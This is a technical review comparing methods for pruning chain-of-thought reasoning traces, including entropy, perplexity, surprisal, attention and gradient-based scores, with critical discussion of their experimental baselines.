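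The definition of step entropy could produce this bias. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* first defines it as the sum of the entropies at a step's tokens. It then proposes the average instead, because the sum depends on length, but its description of the pruning procedure refers back to the sum. If one step has 4 tokens with an entropy of 0.5 nats each and another has 40 tokens with 0.1 nats each, the sums are 2.0 and 4.0. A rule based on sums would remove the short, uncertain step first, while a rule based on averages would start with the long, predictable one. The paper's proof that a step's entropy limits the information it adds about the answer applies to the sum, not to the average. The token counts don't settle which version the experiments used, since short steps might also have a low average entropy.

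The researchers also conclude that a placeholder is critical at high compression. With 80% of steps removed, accuracy was 74% whether the steps were replaced with the SKIP placeholder, a generic mask or the words "and then", or simply deleted. With 90% removed, accuracy was 70% with SKIP or "and then" and 68% with the mask or deletion, a difference of one problem out of 50.

Their tests on standard benchmarks have no random control, but for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, they do include accuracy without any trace:

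| Benchmark | Full trace (%) | 80% of steps removed (%) | No trace (%) | Reduction in trace tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.1 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 18 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 33 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 62.1 | 55 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 56.7 | 43 |

GSM8K can't show which steps matter, because the model did just as well without a reasoning trace. On AIME 2024, pruning removed 5 of the 17 points that the trace had added, but the benchmark has only 30 problems. The most precise measurements come from the 7-billion-parameter model on two collections of about 40,000 and 90,000 problems, where removing 80% of the steps lowered accuracy slightly, by 1.6 and 1.1 points.

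### Perplexity after removal and first-token surprisal

*Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SPIRIT, an algorithm closer to ablation. It removes each step in turn, measures perplexity again and drops the step whose removal leaves perplexity lowest. If a cut would leave a number unexplained, a language model or a person can merge the step into a neighbouring one. For example, "40 − 4 = 36" is merged into the next calculation, which becomes "(40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27".

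SPIRIT has one version for shortening the worked examples in a prompt and another for shortening solutions used in fine-tuning. The first measures the perplexity of the responses that the model then writes to new questions, and the second measures the perplexity of the remaining solution. The fine-tuning version resembles the joint objective of greedy pruning and also tends to remove surprising steps that nothing later relies on, even though it has the same purpose as *Making Slow Thinking Faster*.

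Cui and colleagues did compare SPIRIT with random removal. The table shows accuracy on 500 test questions per task when they shortened the worked examples without merging steps:

| Task and model | All steps (%) | SPIRIT (%) | Random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations, 7 steps cut to 4, Llama-3.1-70B | 99.8 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations, 7 steps cut to 4, Llama-3-8B | 82.0 | 72.6 | 57.0 |
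| Number bases, 12 steps cut to 6, Llama-3.1-70B | 95.6 | 89.2 | 81.6 |
| Number bases, 12 steps cut to 6, Llama-3-8B | 62.4 | 44.6 | 41.8 |

SPIRIT also did better than random removal in the fine-tuning experiments, and random removal did better than removing the steps whose absence raised perplexity most. This ordering is good evidence that measuring perplexity again after removing a step provides useful information. However, the solutions were short and had little repetition, and when an example has only seven steps, the random result depends heavily on which steps are drawn. Cui and colleagues found that using Llama-3-8B's perplexities to select training text for two weaker models worked better than using those models' own perplexities. So a score that is good for choosing training text may not reflect what a particular model's answers depend on.

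Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning the Unsurprising*, object that perplexity measures fluency more than logical importance. Their method, ASAP, shortens traces for programming problems in two stages. In the first, a language model writes a brief solution from the question and answer, then cuts the original trace down to the passages that support it. In the second, ASAP scores each remaining step by the self-information of its first token and removes the lowest-scoring steps until the trace fits a token limit. It uses the first token because a surprising one often marks a new idea, while a predictable one marks a continuation. But the score ignores the rest of the step. "So we multiply" would score 3.00 nats because of "So", whatever came after it.

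They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model on the shortened traces and tested it on 268 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark:

| Training traces | Accuracy (%) | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshortened | 31.0 | 8,289 |
| SPIRIT | 33.6 | 7,892 |
| ASAP, language-model stage only | 31.7 | 8,061 |
| ASAP, first-token stage only | 35.1 | 7,735 |
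| ASAP, both stages | 36.2 | 6,035 |

Most of ASAP's accuracy gain depends on the first-token stage. That stage also enforces the token limit, so the gain could come from training on shorter traces instead of from the choice of steps. ASAP's training traces averaged 3,178 tokens, compared with 6,082 for SPIRIT and 13,023 for the originals. The evaluation stopped every response at 10,000 tokens, which favours models that write less. ASAP solved seven more problems than SPIRIT. Testing a version that removed steps at random to meet the same limit would show how many of those seven were due to the score.

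In the same experiments, self-information did less well as a score for single tokens. Fine-tuning with Selective Context, which deletes the most predictable text, lowered the share of problems the model solved from 25.4% to 16.8%.

### Removing high-entropy tokens

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, make the opposite claim. They compute the entropy at every token of a finished trace, keep only the lowest-entropy tokens and have the model write its final answer from those. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks stayed stable or rose when they kept 80% or 60% of the tokens, but dropped sharply at 40%. They conclude that high-entropy tokens mainly cause excessive exploration, and that removing them reduces noise.

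The pruning test doesn't support the claim about exploration. By the time the trace is complete, a hesitation such as "Wait" has already led to the text after it. Deleting the word then doesn't undo that effect, so the test shows only that the model can still answer from the remaining tokens. The test also has no random baseline.

This result conflicts less with *Making Slow Thinking Faster* than it first appears to. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* also reports removing single low-entropy tokens instead of whole steps. Accuracy then fell sharply after only 20% of the tokens had been removed, which the paper attributes to broken syntax. Huang and colleagues keep low-entropy tokens, so the two papers' results for single tokens are compatible. Huang and colleagues did not test removing whole steps.

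Huang and colleagues also train models with a reward that depends on entropy. A correct response gets a lower reward if the average entropy of its trace exceeds that of its final answer section. This cut Qwen3-4B's average response from 8,614 tokens to 3,498, while accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.5%. Reinforcement learning without the entropy term reached 83.1% with 7,596 tokens, so the loss in accuracy is larger against that baseline. The reward evidently works well for shortening responses, but it changes what the model writes, so the results don't show which tokens of an existing trace the answer needs.

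*ETR* (2026) takes a third position, that the direction of change in entropy matters more than its level. Traces in which entropy mostly declined were substantially shorter, and training a DeepSeek-distilled model with a reward for such declines shortened its traces by 67% while raising its accuracy. This result also concerns how to train a model and doesn't show which text can be pruned from a trace.

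### A comparison with random selection

Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (July 2026) tested both pruning rules against random choice in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*. They used six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss families. They tested them on mathematics problems from three years of AIME and from MATH-500, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

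Each model wrote eight traces per question, and the researchers discarded any that didn't finish within 16,384 tokens. They kept between 1% and 90% of each remaining trace's tokens, choosing whole sentences by low average entropy, by high average entropy or at random. They measured this budget in tokens, so short sentences had no automatic advantage. They then added a phrase that introduces the answer and gave the model at most 64 tokens to complete it, which left little room to redo the reasoning.

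They divided the accuracy at each budget by the accuracy with the full trace and took the area under the resulting curve. An area of 1 would mean that pruning made no difference on average. The table gives the area for random sentences and the change from using entropy instead:

| Model | AIME 2025: random | Keep low entropy | Keep high entropy | ZebraLogic: random | Keep low entropy | Keep high entropy |
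|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | −0.001 | −0.080 | 0.950 | −0.045 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.932 | +0.011 | −0.064 | 0.951 | −0.043 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.777 | −0.001 | −0.082 | 0.936 | −0.016 | −0.018 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.914 | −0.124 | −0.056 | 0.973 | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.872 | −0.129 | −0.060 | 0.876 | −0.026 | −0.052 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.832 | −0.023 | −0.082 | 0.888 | +0.016 | −0.027 |

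Keeping low-entropy sentences beat random choice by at least 0.01 in seven of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, and keeping high-entropy sentences did so in three. The largest gain was 0.03, and the largest loss was 0.14. Candussio and colleagues write that random pruning dominated for every model and domain, which is slightly too strong. For example, keeping low-entropy sentences helped Qwen3-14B a little on four of the six datasets. The results support their weaker claim that neither rule reliably beats random choice.

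Their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they are computed as if the eight traces for a question were independent, when traces for the same question tend to succeed or fail together. This makes the small differences in the table even less trustworthy, but it hardly affects the main finding that there is no consistent gain.

Repetition may explain why random choice works so well. If k sentences of a trace state the answer and each has an independent chance r of being kept, at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. With ten such sentences and a budget of 20%, this is 89%. The model can then copy the answer without the derivation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* removes sentences that state the answer, but Candussio and colleagues don't report doing so. Their test therefore measures how well each rule preserves text the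 model can answer from, and is weaker evidence about which parts of the derivation matter. Repetition might also explain some of the losses from keeping low-entropy sentences. A repeated sentence is easy to predict, so this rule may fill its budget with copies.

### Digits and single tokens

When Candussio and colleagues selected single tokens instead of sentences, the low-entropy rule did much better than chance for some models. On the three AIME sets, it raised the area by 0.27 to 0.36 for the two Qwen models and the smaller Gemma model. They also report an advantage for the larger Gemma model, but the effect was negligible or negative for both gpt-oss models. On GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, most differences were close to zero. The largest exception was a gain of 0.09 for gpt-oss-20b on ZebraLogic.

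They suspected digits were responsible. Once the text makes clear that a number comes next, the model has about ten options for a single-digit token, so entropy at digits is usually low. In mathematics, digits also carry much of the content. A rule that keeps low-entropy tokens will therefore keep many intermediate results, even if low entropy is unrelated to importance.

To check, they ran the low-entropy rule without digits and a rule that kept only tokens containing digits. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the area was 0.49 with random tokens and 0.82 with low-entropy tokens. It fell to 0.00 when the low-entropy rule excluded digits, so the advantage clearly depends on them. But keeping only tokens with digits gave an area of just 0.05, so digits don't explain the advantage by themselves.

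In one example, a MATH-500 problem asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27. Candussio and colleagues kept 10% of a trace by gpt-oss-20b. When they kept low-entropy tokens, which were mostly digits mixed with operators and a variable, the model answered 27. When they kept only digits, it answered 729, although "27" appeared several times in the kept text. The model probably could not tell which digits belonged together or what they stood for.

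### Restoring the original hidden states

In the experiments so far, the model computed new hidden states from the shortened text. Candussio and colleagues also tried **activation patching**. They ran the model on the full trace and saved the hidden state of every token at every layer. They then ran it on the shortened text, but replaced the hidden states of the kept tokens with the saved ones. The patched and unpatched runs use the same shortened text and differ only in their hidden states.

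The table shows how much of a trace each rule had to keep to retain at least 90% of full-trace accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models:

| Tokens kept | Without patching | With patching |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low entropy | 47% | 22% |
| High entropy | 93% | 78% |
| Low entropy, no digits | full trace | 70% |
| Digits only | full trace | 9% |

The 9% result shows that the hidden states at digits, taken together, hold nearly everything the model needs to answer an AIME problem. It does not show that the digits alone are enough. In the full trace, the "84" in "That makes 84 eggs" attends to the earlier text, so its hidden state can record that this number is the total and that it counts eggs. Patching preserves this information even though the words are gone.

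This is specific to AIME, where every answer is a whole number. On AIME, patched digits beat patched random tokens for all six models. On MATH-500, which also has answers such as fractions and algebraic expressions, patched digits did worse than random tokens for three of the six. On ZebraLogic, they did worse for all six, by 0.12 to 0.43.

The results suggest that many different sets of hidden states are sufficient, and that for AIME problems some of these sets are small and easy to describe. Candussio and colleagues conclude that information about the task is spread across the trace and not concentrated in a few tokens that a simple rule could find. A random third of the hidden states was enough, which supports the claim that the information is spread out. The claim about simple rules is hard to reconcile with the digit result, because "keep the digits" is a simple rule and it found a sufficient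 9%.

### How far the comparison answers the earlier studies

The July 2026 comparison differs from *Making Slow Thinking Faster* in too many ways to count as a replication. It averages entropy, whereas the earlier procedure apparently summed it, and it selects sentences instead of paragraphs. It also deletes text without leaving a placeholder, requires the model to answer immediately, and includes no DeepSeek model. The earlier result could therefore hold for its own rule and models. But if the rule worked because it summed entropy, it worked partly by choosing short steps, which would not support the claim that predictable steps are redundant. A direct test would use the same DeepSeek traces to compare pruning low-entropy steps with pruning the shortest steps and pruning random steps with the same number of tokens.

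Much of a long reasoning trace can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but removing random sentences often works just as well. The evidence for pruning is therefore stronger than the evidence that predictability or surprise shows which text to prune.

For *PEAR*, the comparison confirms that low-entropy tokens are better to keep in competition mathematics, at least for some models, but it gives little support to the idea that removing the other tokens improves accuracy. Without patching, low-entropy tokens did better than the full trace in only 2.5% of the conditions tested, and the confidence interval included equal accuracy in all of these.

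Candussio and colleagues did not test first-token surprisal or perplexity after removal. SPIRIT has beaten random removal on short solutions, while the entropy rules did not beat random removal on long traces. It is unknown whether SPIRIT or ASAP would beat it on long traces, because the LiveCodeBench comparison did not include random removal.

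## Scores from attention

Attention scores need no backward pass and, unlike self-information, can depend on the answer. But an attention weight shows only how strongly a head draws on a token, not how that affects the answer. The more successful attention scores are fitted using ablations to relate the weights to this effect.

### Four ways to combine the weights

Let αₕ(i → t) be the weight that head h gives token t when the model processes position i. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of positions has 1,024 weights, and a score has to combine them. H is the total number of heads and T is the last position in the text.

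**Answer attention** averages the weights over all heads and over the set P of positions from which the model predicts the answer's tokens:

answer attention(t) = (1 / (H · |P|)) · Σₕ Σ_{i in P} αₕ(i → t)

**Later-token attention** averages over every position after t, including those in the rest of the trace:

later-token attention(t) = (1 / (H · (T − t))) · Σₕ Σ_{i > t} αₕ(i → t)

The **heavy-hitter score** is the same sum without the division:

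heavy-hitter(t) = Σₕ Σ_{i > t} αₕ(i → t)

The summed score comes from H2O, a 2023 cache-eviction method that drops the tokens with the lowest totals. The sum makes sense for managing memory, but it strongly favours early tokens because they can receive attention from more later positions. If every head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it, the tenth token in a text of 4,208 tokens would receive a total of about 6.0 per head, and the 4,000th about 0.05. Averaging instead of summing reduces this ratio from about 120 to about 6, but some bias remains because later positions divide their attention among more tokens.

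**Attention rollout**, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to follow information through intermediate positions. It averages the heads in each layer l to get one matrix Āₗ, mixes this equally with the identity matrix I, and multiplies the results across the L layers:

R = (½Ā_L + ½I) · … · (½Ā₂ + ½I) · (½Ā₁ + ½I)

The identity matrix represents the part of each hidden state that carries over from one layer to the next. The score of token t is the entry of R in the answer position's row and t's column.

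In a hypothetical two-layer model, the answer position never attends to "84". In layer 1, the full stop after "84" puts a weight of 0.6 on "84", and the answer position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the answer position puts 0.8 on the full stop and the rest on itself. Answer attention gives "84" a score of zero, while rollout gives it (½ · 0.8) · (½ · 0.6) = 0.12. Rollout would give the same score even if the full stop had picked up only the fact that a calculation had ended, because it multiplies attention weights regardless of what information moved. It also assumes that half of every hidden state comes from attention.

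### Why a weight is not an effect

An attention head sums the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so a token's contribution depends on both its weight and its value vector. Let cₜ be the amount by which one unit of weight on token t would raise the log-odds of the answer through this head. A token with a weight of 0.6 and c = 0.02 contributes 0.012. A token with a weight of 0.05 and c = 4 contributes 0.2, almost 17 times as much with a twelfth of the weight. Unlike the weight, c can also be negative, as it might be for an arithmetic slip. A high attention score therefore doesn't show whether a token supported the answer or counted against it.

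Even the product αc is not the effect of removing the token, because the remaining weights still have to sum to one. If the total contribution of the head is C, and blocking token t leaves the other tokens' relative weights and values unchanged, the contribution falls by

α(c − C) / (1 − α)

Suppose the other 0.35 of the weight goes to tokens that contribute nothing, so C is 0.212. Blocking the second token lowers C by about 0.20, as expected. Blocking the first token raises C to 0.5, because the second token's weight grows from 0.05 to 0.125. So the first token, despite having the largest weight, affected C mainly by reducing the weight on the second.

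An attention head must distribute a total weight of one even if no earlier token is relevant to it, and many models put the spare weight on the first token of the text or on punctuation. These tokens, called **attention sinks**, often have small value vectors, so they add little to the head's output despite receiving a lot of attention. The first token usually belongs to the prompt, so a ranking of trace tokens leaves it out, but full stops and line breaks inside the trace can also be sinks.

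Many heads also serve purposes unrelated to the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and listed a kicker's field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on those three numbers in the report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 put high weights on seemingly unrelated words, and the average over all heads was highest for a token that looked arbitrary. Averaging can hide a useful head. If one head out of 1,024 puts 0.9 of its weight on "84", this adds less than 0.001 to the average, and a slight preference for full stops among the other heads would outweigh it.

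The last difficulty is that attention weights apply to positions rather than words. The answer position can get the number from later tokens that have copied it, without attending to "84", and a high weight on "84" may reflect earlier text stored in its hidden state rather than the digits. Later-token attention includes the first step of such copying but doesn't measure whether the copy reached the answer.

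Correcting for the value vectors in a single layer doesn't seem to be enough. The one-layer shortcut that Wei and colleagues tested accounts for them but reached less than half of AttriCoT's area on GSM8K for all four models. Fine-tuning the short network between that layer and the output helped for only one of the models.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of this debate predates reasoning models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention on a range of language tasks and found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions, and concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations.

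Neither finding is decisive. Gradients have their own failures, such as saturation, so we can't tell from a low correlation which of the two measures is wrong. And if two tokens have the same value vector, attention weight can shift from one to the other without changing the head's output. This makes the weights arbitrary, but only between tokens that are interchangeable anyway, like the two copies of "84".

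Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation and that a test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four checks:

- replacing the learned weights with equal ones, to see whether the task needs attention at all
- training with several random seeds, to see how much the weights vary by chance
- reusing a trained model's frozen weights in a simpler diagnostic model
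- training an adversarial model from start to finish, instead of altering the weights of a finished one

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) found adversarial attention weights, but these did poorly in the diagnostic model. The original weights therefore contained useful information that the alternatives lacked. This is good evidence against the claim that the weights are arbitrary, but a weight can be informative without measuring the effect of removing a token.

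This exchange concerned recurrent networks, an older architecture, so its results don't carry over directly to a model with a thousand heads. Another 2019 study, by Serrano and Smith, is more relevant to removal. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' summary, attention weights predicted the effect of setting a weight to zero, but gradients predicted it better. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues more generally that faithful importance scores for input tokens should come from methods designed to produce them.

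Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a partial fix for transformers in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They multiply each attention weight by the token's transformed value vector and take the length of the result, ‖αf(x)‖. A sink with a large weight and a tiny value vector then scores low. Later work extended the idea to the other parts of the attention block. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), for example, shortens prompts with a version that accounts for residual connections, which carry the old hidden state forward, and for layer normalisation, which rescales it. But a vector's length doesn't show whether its direction matters for the answer, so a long vector that only helps the model choose a punctuation mark would still score high.

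### Attention at the end of the reasoning

Reasoning models close their traces with a special end-of-thinking marker. Lan, Dai and Li (2026), in *CRISP*, examined attention maps of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model on GSM8K problems. In the deeper layers, the positions in the answer attended mostly to this marker and much less to the trace itself. They take this as a sign that the model gathers the reasoning into the marker's hidden state, and so they score each step by the attention it receives from the marker:

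S(step) = (1 / number of tokens in the step) · Σₜ Σₕ αₕ(marker → t)

The attention maps alone can't establish that the marker plays this role, because a marker that served only as a sink would also attract a lot of attention. Lan and colleagues provide better evidence with an ablation. They removed steps from traces for GSM8K and MATH-500 problems and measured the perplexity of the final answer. Perplexity rose sharply when they removed the steps with the most attention and only slightly when they removed those with the least. Removing steps at random gave a perplexity in between.

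This shows that attention from the marker carries some information about fixed-trace effects. The reason may be that the last steps of a trace often state the answer. If those steps also receive the most attention because they are close to the marker, removing the highest-scoring steps deletes the answer. Comparing this with removing steps from the end backwards, without using attention, would show how much the score adds. *FROST* (2026) also found that attention from the point where the answer begins was far higher for a few parts of a trace than for the rest, but that finding concerns only the attention weights.

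CRISP uses the attention score to shorten traces for training. The score determines which edits to a step are allowed:

| Step | Allowed edits |
|---|---|
| Similar in meaning to the previous kept text | Merge |
| Lowest 20% by attention | Delete or rewrite |
| Middle 50% | Rewrite |
| Highest 30% | Keep or rewrite |

When several edits are possible, the method picks the one with the largest increase in the correct answer's log-likelihood after subtracting a length penalty. A language model does the rewriting and merging. A language model that is also given the original trace then smooths the result into coherent text.

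Lan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on shortened traces for 2,500 problems:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.8 | 90.1 | 1,376 | 374 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 87.4 | 84.2 | 3,053 | 1,146 |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 4,483 | 2,180 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 81.6 | 80.6 | 1,669 | 587 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 78.2 | 75.0 | 3,515 | 1,813 |
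| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 5,265 | 2,607 |

They describe this as a 50–60% reduction in tokens without loss of accuracy. The larger model's average accuracy rose from 83.6% to 83.9%, but only because it solved two more of the 40 AMC problems. Both models lost about three points on MATH-500, a small loss given that their responses were at most half as long.

These results are only partly due to attention. The search rewrote 57% of the steps, merged 18%, kept 3% unchanged and deleted the remaining 21% or so. Without the final smoothing, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.2% to 70.6% for the larger model and from 75.0% to 57.6% for the smaller one. The answer log-likelihood also guided the choice of edits. Isolating the contribution of attention would require running the same procedure with random scores in place of S.

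### Learning which heads matter

CRISP adds up all heads equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn a coefficient θₕ for each head, in a method they call AT2. The score of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · (attention that s receives in head h)

where the attention is summed over the tokens of s and averaged over the tokens of the text to be explained. With equal coefficients this is average attention, which is where the training starts.

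A simple case shows why fitted coefficients can work when a plain average fails. Suppose that head A copies results and head B attends to the first word of a sentence:

| Token | Weight in head A | Weight in head B | Average | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "84" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 2.11 |
| "So" | 0 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0 |

The average ranks "So" slightly higher. If we set the coefficients to 2.34 for head A and 0 for head B, the scores match both effects. The coefficient replaces c, the value vector's contribution. These coefficients work for new text only if a unit of attention in head A has about the same effect there. A fitted coefficient also doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, because a head that merely tends to attend to numbers would also be a useful predictor.

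To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 examples and ablate each one 32 times, each time blocking attention to a random subset of the tokens, half of them on average. They then adjust θ so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the text the model originally wrote. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new example takes less than half the time of a forward pass, even if the software has to recompute attention weights it didn't store.

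Random ablation also changes what the score measures. Suppose there are two copies of "84", either of which is enough. Removing one has no effect if the other is present and lowers the log-odds by 6 if the other is absent. When each copy is present half the time, a linear fit therefore gives each a score of 3, while leave-one-out gives 0. But the score halves with every further copy. With ten copies, each one matters only if the other nine are absent, so its score drops to about 0.01.

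Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on traces from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model. They used DROP, whose questions require reasoning about a passage, and Global Opinions QA, which has opinion questions on world affairs. They measured how much the response's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities under random ablations. On both measures, AT2 did better than average attention and the L1 norm of the gradient, and about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each example with many ablations. Coefficients learned from a general set of reasoning problems worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

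This is strong evidence that attention weights contain information about fixed-trace effects that a plain average loses. The test somewhat favours AT2, since AT2 is trained on the same kind of ablation, while the gradient norm has no training and ignores the direction of the effect. The experiment also scored sentences of the final response, which often restates parts of the trace, and on DROP the sources included the passage as well as the reasoning. It is less clear how well the method would work for a bare numerical answer after thousands of tokens of mathematics.

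*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar approach to a model that reasons about images. It uses the average attention in each of 1,152 heads to predict the effect of blocking an image region. These features come only from examples with correct final answers, so the predictor may be less reliable at explaining mistakes.

### Predicting the effect of deletion

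Singh and Hakkani-Tür used the same idea to predict the measurements behind greedy pruning. For each token of a trace by Llama-3.1-8B, they computed the average attention it received from later tokens in each head. They then trained a small two-layer network to predict, from these averages, the log-likelihood that remains after deleting the token. After training on 200 GSM8K traces, the network's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the true values on 1,000 other traces.

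The result probably reflects effects on the remaining trace as well as on the answer. Singh and Hakkani-Tür don't name an objective for this experiment, so they presumably used their default joint objective, which covers both. Attention from later tokens is a natural predictor of how much those tokens relied on the deleted one, so a high correlation would be unsurprising even if the network could not predict the effect on the answer.

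How they calculated the correlation also matters, and they don't specify it. Suppose one trace has a joint log-likelihood of −20 nats and another −80, and deleting a token shifts either by only a few nats. If they pooled the tokens of all traces, a network that could only tell long traces from short ones would achieve a high correlation without ranking the tokens within any trace. Their stated aim of capturing relative importance suggests they compared tokens within each trace, in which case 0.88 is impressive for so little training data.

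Greedy pruning based on such predictions would have to recompute the attention as it removed tokens, because the effect of deleting a token changes as the trace shrinks. This would still save a lot of compute, since each round would need one forward pass instead of one for every remaining token.

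## Comparisons of the scores on the same traces

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of score at a time, on different models and tasks, so they don't rank gradients, self-information and attention against each other. Two groups have applied several scores to the same traces, trained models on the tokens each score kept, and compared the models' accuracy. Two others have masked the highest-ranked tokens and measured how quickly the model's response became less likely.

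### Necessity and sufficiency

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues introduced MIST, a pruning score that combines two measurements for each token. **Necessity** is the fall in the answer log-likelihood when the token's hidden state is set to zero and the rest of the trace stays:

φᵢ = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x, c with hᵢ = 0)

This is a fixed-trace effect. **Sufficiency** starts from the question alone, with no trace. Zhao and colleagues take the token's hidden state from the full trace, copy it over the hidden state at the last position of the question, and measure the gain in the answer log-likelihood:

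ψᵢ = log p(a | x, hᵢ copied into the last position) − log p(a | x)

Zhao and colleagues computed necessity and sufficiency exactly for 100 reference solutions from MATH, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special training in long reasoning. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.07, and their top 30% of tokens overlapped by 28%, close to the 30% expected from unrelated rankings. Zhao and colleagues call the measures complementary, but these results show only that they are unrelated, which could also happen if sufficiency were mostly noise. Sufficiency isn't just noise, because copying in the tokens with the highest sufficiency recovered much more of the answer's likelihood than copying in random tokens or vectors of the same length.

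A token may have high sufficiency simply because it tends to come just before the answer, whatever it contributes to the reasoning. In the later layers, the hidden state at a position mostly encodes the model's prediction of the next token. After "7 × 12 =", the model is about to write "84", so the late hidden state at "=" already favours 84. Copying it into the last position of the question should make the model answer 84. The late hidden state at "84" favours a full stop instead. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the answer is $120, and the tokens with high sufficiency include ones for spending, currency and equality. They regard these as context that carries information about the answer, but such tokens also tend to come just before the answer, which could explain their scores.

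### The estimates and their accuracy

Measuring necessity and sufficiency exactly takes an extra pass per token, so MIST estimates both from gradients at each layer. The necessity estimate is gradient times activation. The sufficiency estimate at layer l is

g⁽ˡ⁾ · (hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ − h₀⁽ˡ⁾)

where h₀ is the original hidden state at the last position of the question and g is the gradient there. Both are the same for every token in the trace, so this estimate ranks tokens only by how far their hidden states point in one fixed direction. Scoring a whole trace takes two forward and two backward passes.

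To combine the layers, Zhao and colleagues weight each one by how strongly its additions to the trace's hidden states push towards the answer token, averaged over the trace, and set negative weights to zero. They standardise the necessity and sufficiency scores within each trace and weight them 60% and 40% in the total.

Nearly all the weight falls on the late layers, where little attention remains to carry information between positions. If an earlier layer has copied "84" to another position, the late-layer gradient at "84" reflects little of that copy's effect. The weighted sum also doesn't estimate the effect of any single edit, because hidden states carry over from layer to layer and the sum counts much of the same content repeatedly. Still, when Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pruned traces, giving all layers equal weight instead lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.8 to 4.6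 points, depending on the retention budget.

They also compared the estimates with the exact measurements on GSM8K, again with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Tokens chosen by both estimate and exact measurement | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 72% | 81% |
| Sufficiency | 68% | 76% |
| Chance | 30% | 50% |

The agreement is well above chance, but more than a quarter of the tokens in the estimated top 30% are not in the top 30% by the exact measurement. That measurement involves zeroing a hidden state, which may differ from deleting the token. The traces were also short, at no more than 512 tokens.

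A second test compared the sizes of effects instead of their ranks. Zhao and colleagues gradually scaled down one token's hidden state at one layer and compared the fall in the answer log-likelihood with the straight line that the gradient predicts. The median fall was within about 10% of the line. This does not necessarily contradict the toy model, where saturation made the estimate for "84" almost 20 times too small. The test included token-layer pairs with effects as small as 0.00001 nats, and a straight line fits small changes well in almost any smooth function. The median could also be close to the line even if the estimates were badly wrong for the few tokens that matter most.

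### Training on the tokens each score keeps

The main comparison follows TokenSkip's training recipe. TokenSkip scores tokens with LLMLingua-2, a classifier trained on labels produced with GPT-4. The classifier reads the whole trace in both directions and outputs the probability that each token is important, without using the model that wrote the trace.

Zhao and colleagues had each model solve the training problems and kept the traces that reached the correct answer. They pruned these same traces with each score, keeping between 50% and 90% of the tokens. For each score, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, to fine-tune the model on a mixture of pruned and full traces. At test time, they prompted the model to cut its reasoning by a stated percentage.

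The table gives the average change in accuracy across the five budgets, compared with a model trained on full traces. The percentage reduction in output length is in brackets.

| Score | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | −2.4 (21.3) | −1.3 (13.4) | +5.3 (9.3) | +1.2 (10.6) |
| TokenSkip | −4.3 (20.0) | −2.1 (10.4) | −4.1 (10.2) | −2.3 (13.8) |
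| Gradient norm | −11.9 (8.9) | −9.2 (14.8) | −6.6 (3.9) | −3.8 (7.2) |
| Self-information | −29.2 (17.6) | −39.5 (25.6) | −14.1 (8.5) | −14.1 (11.1) |
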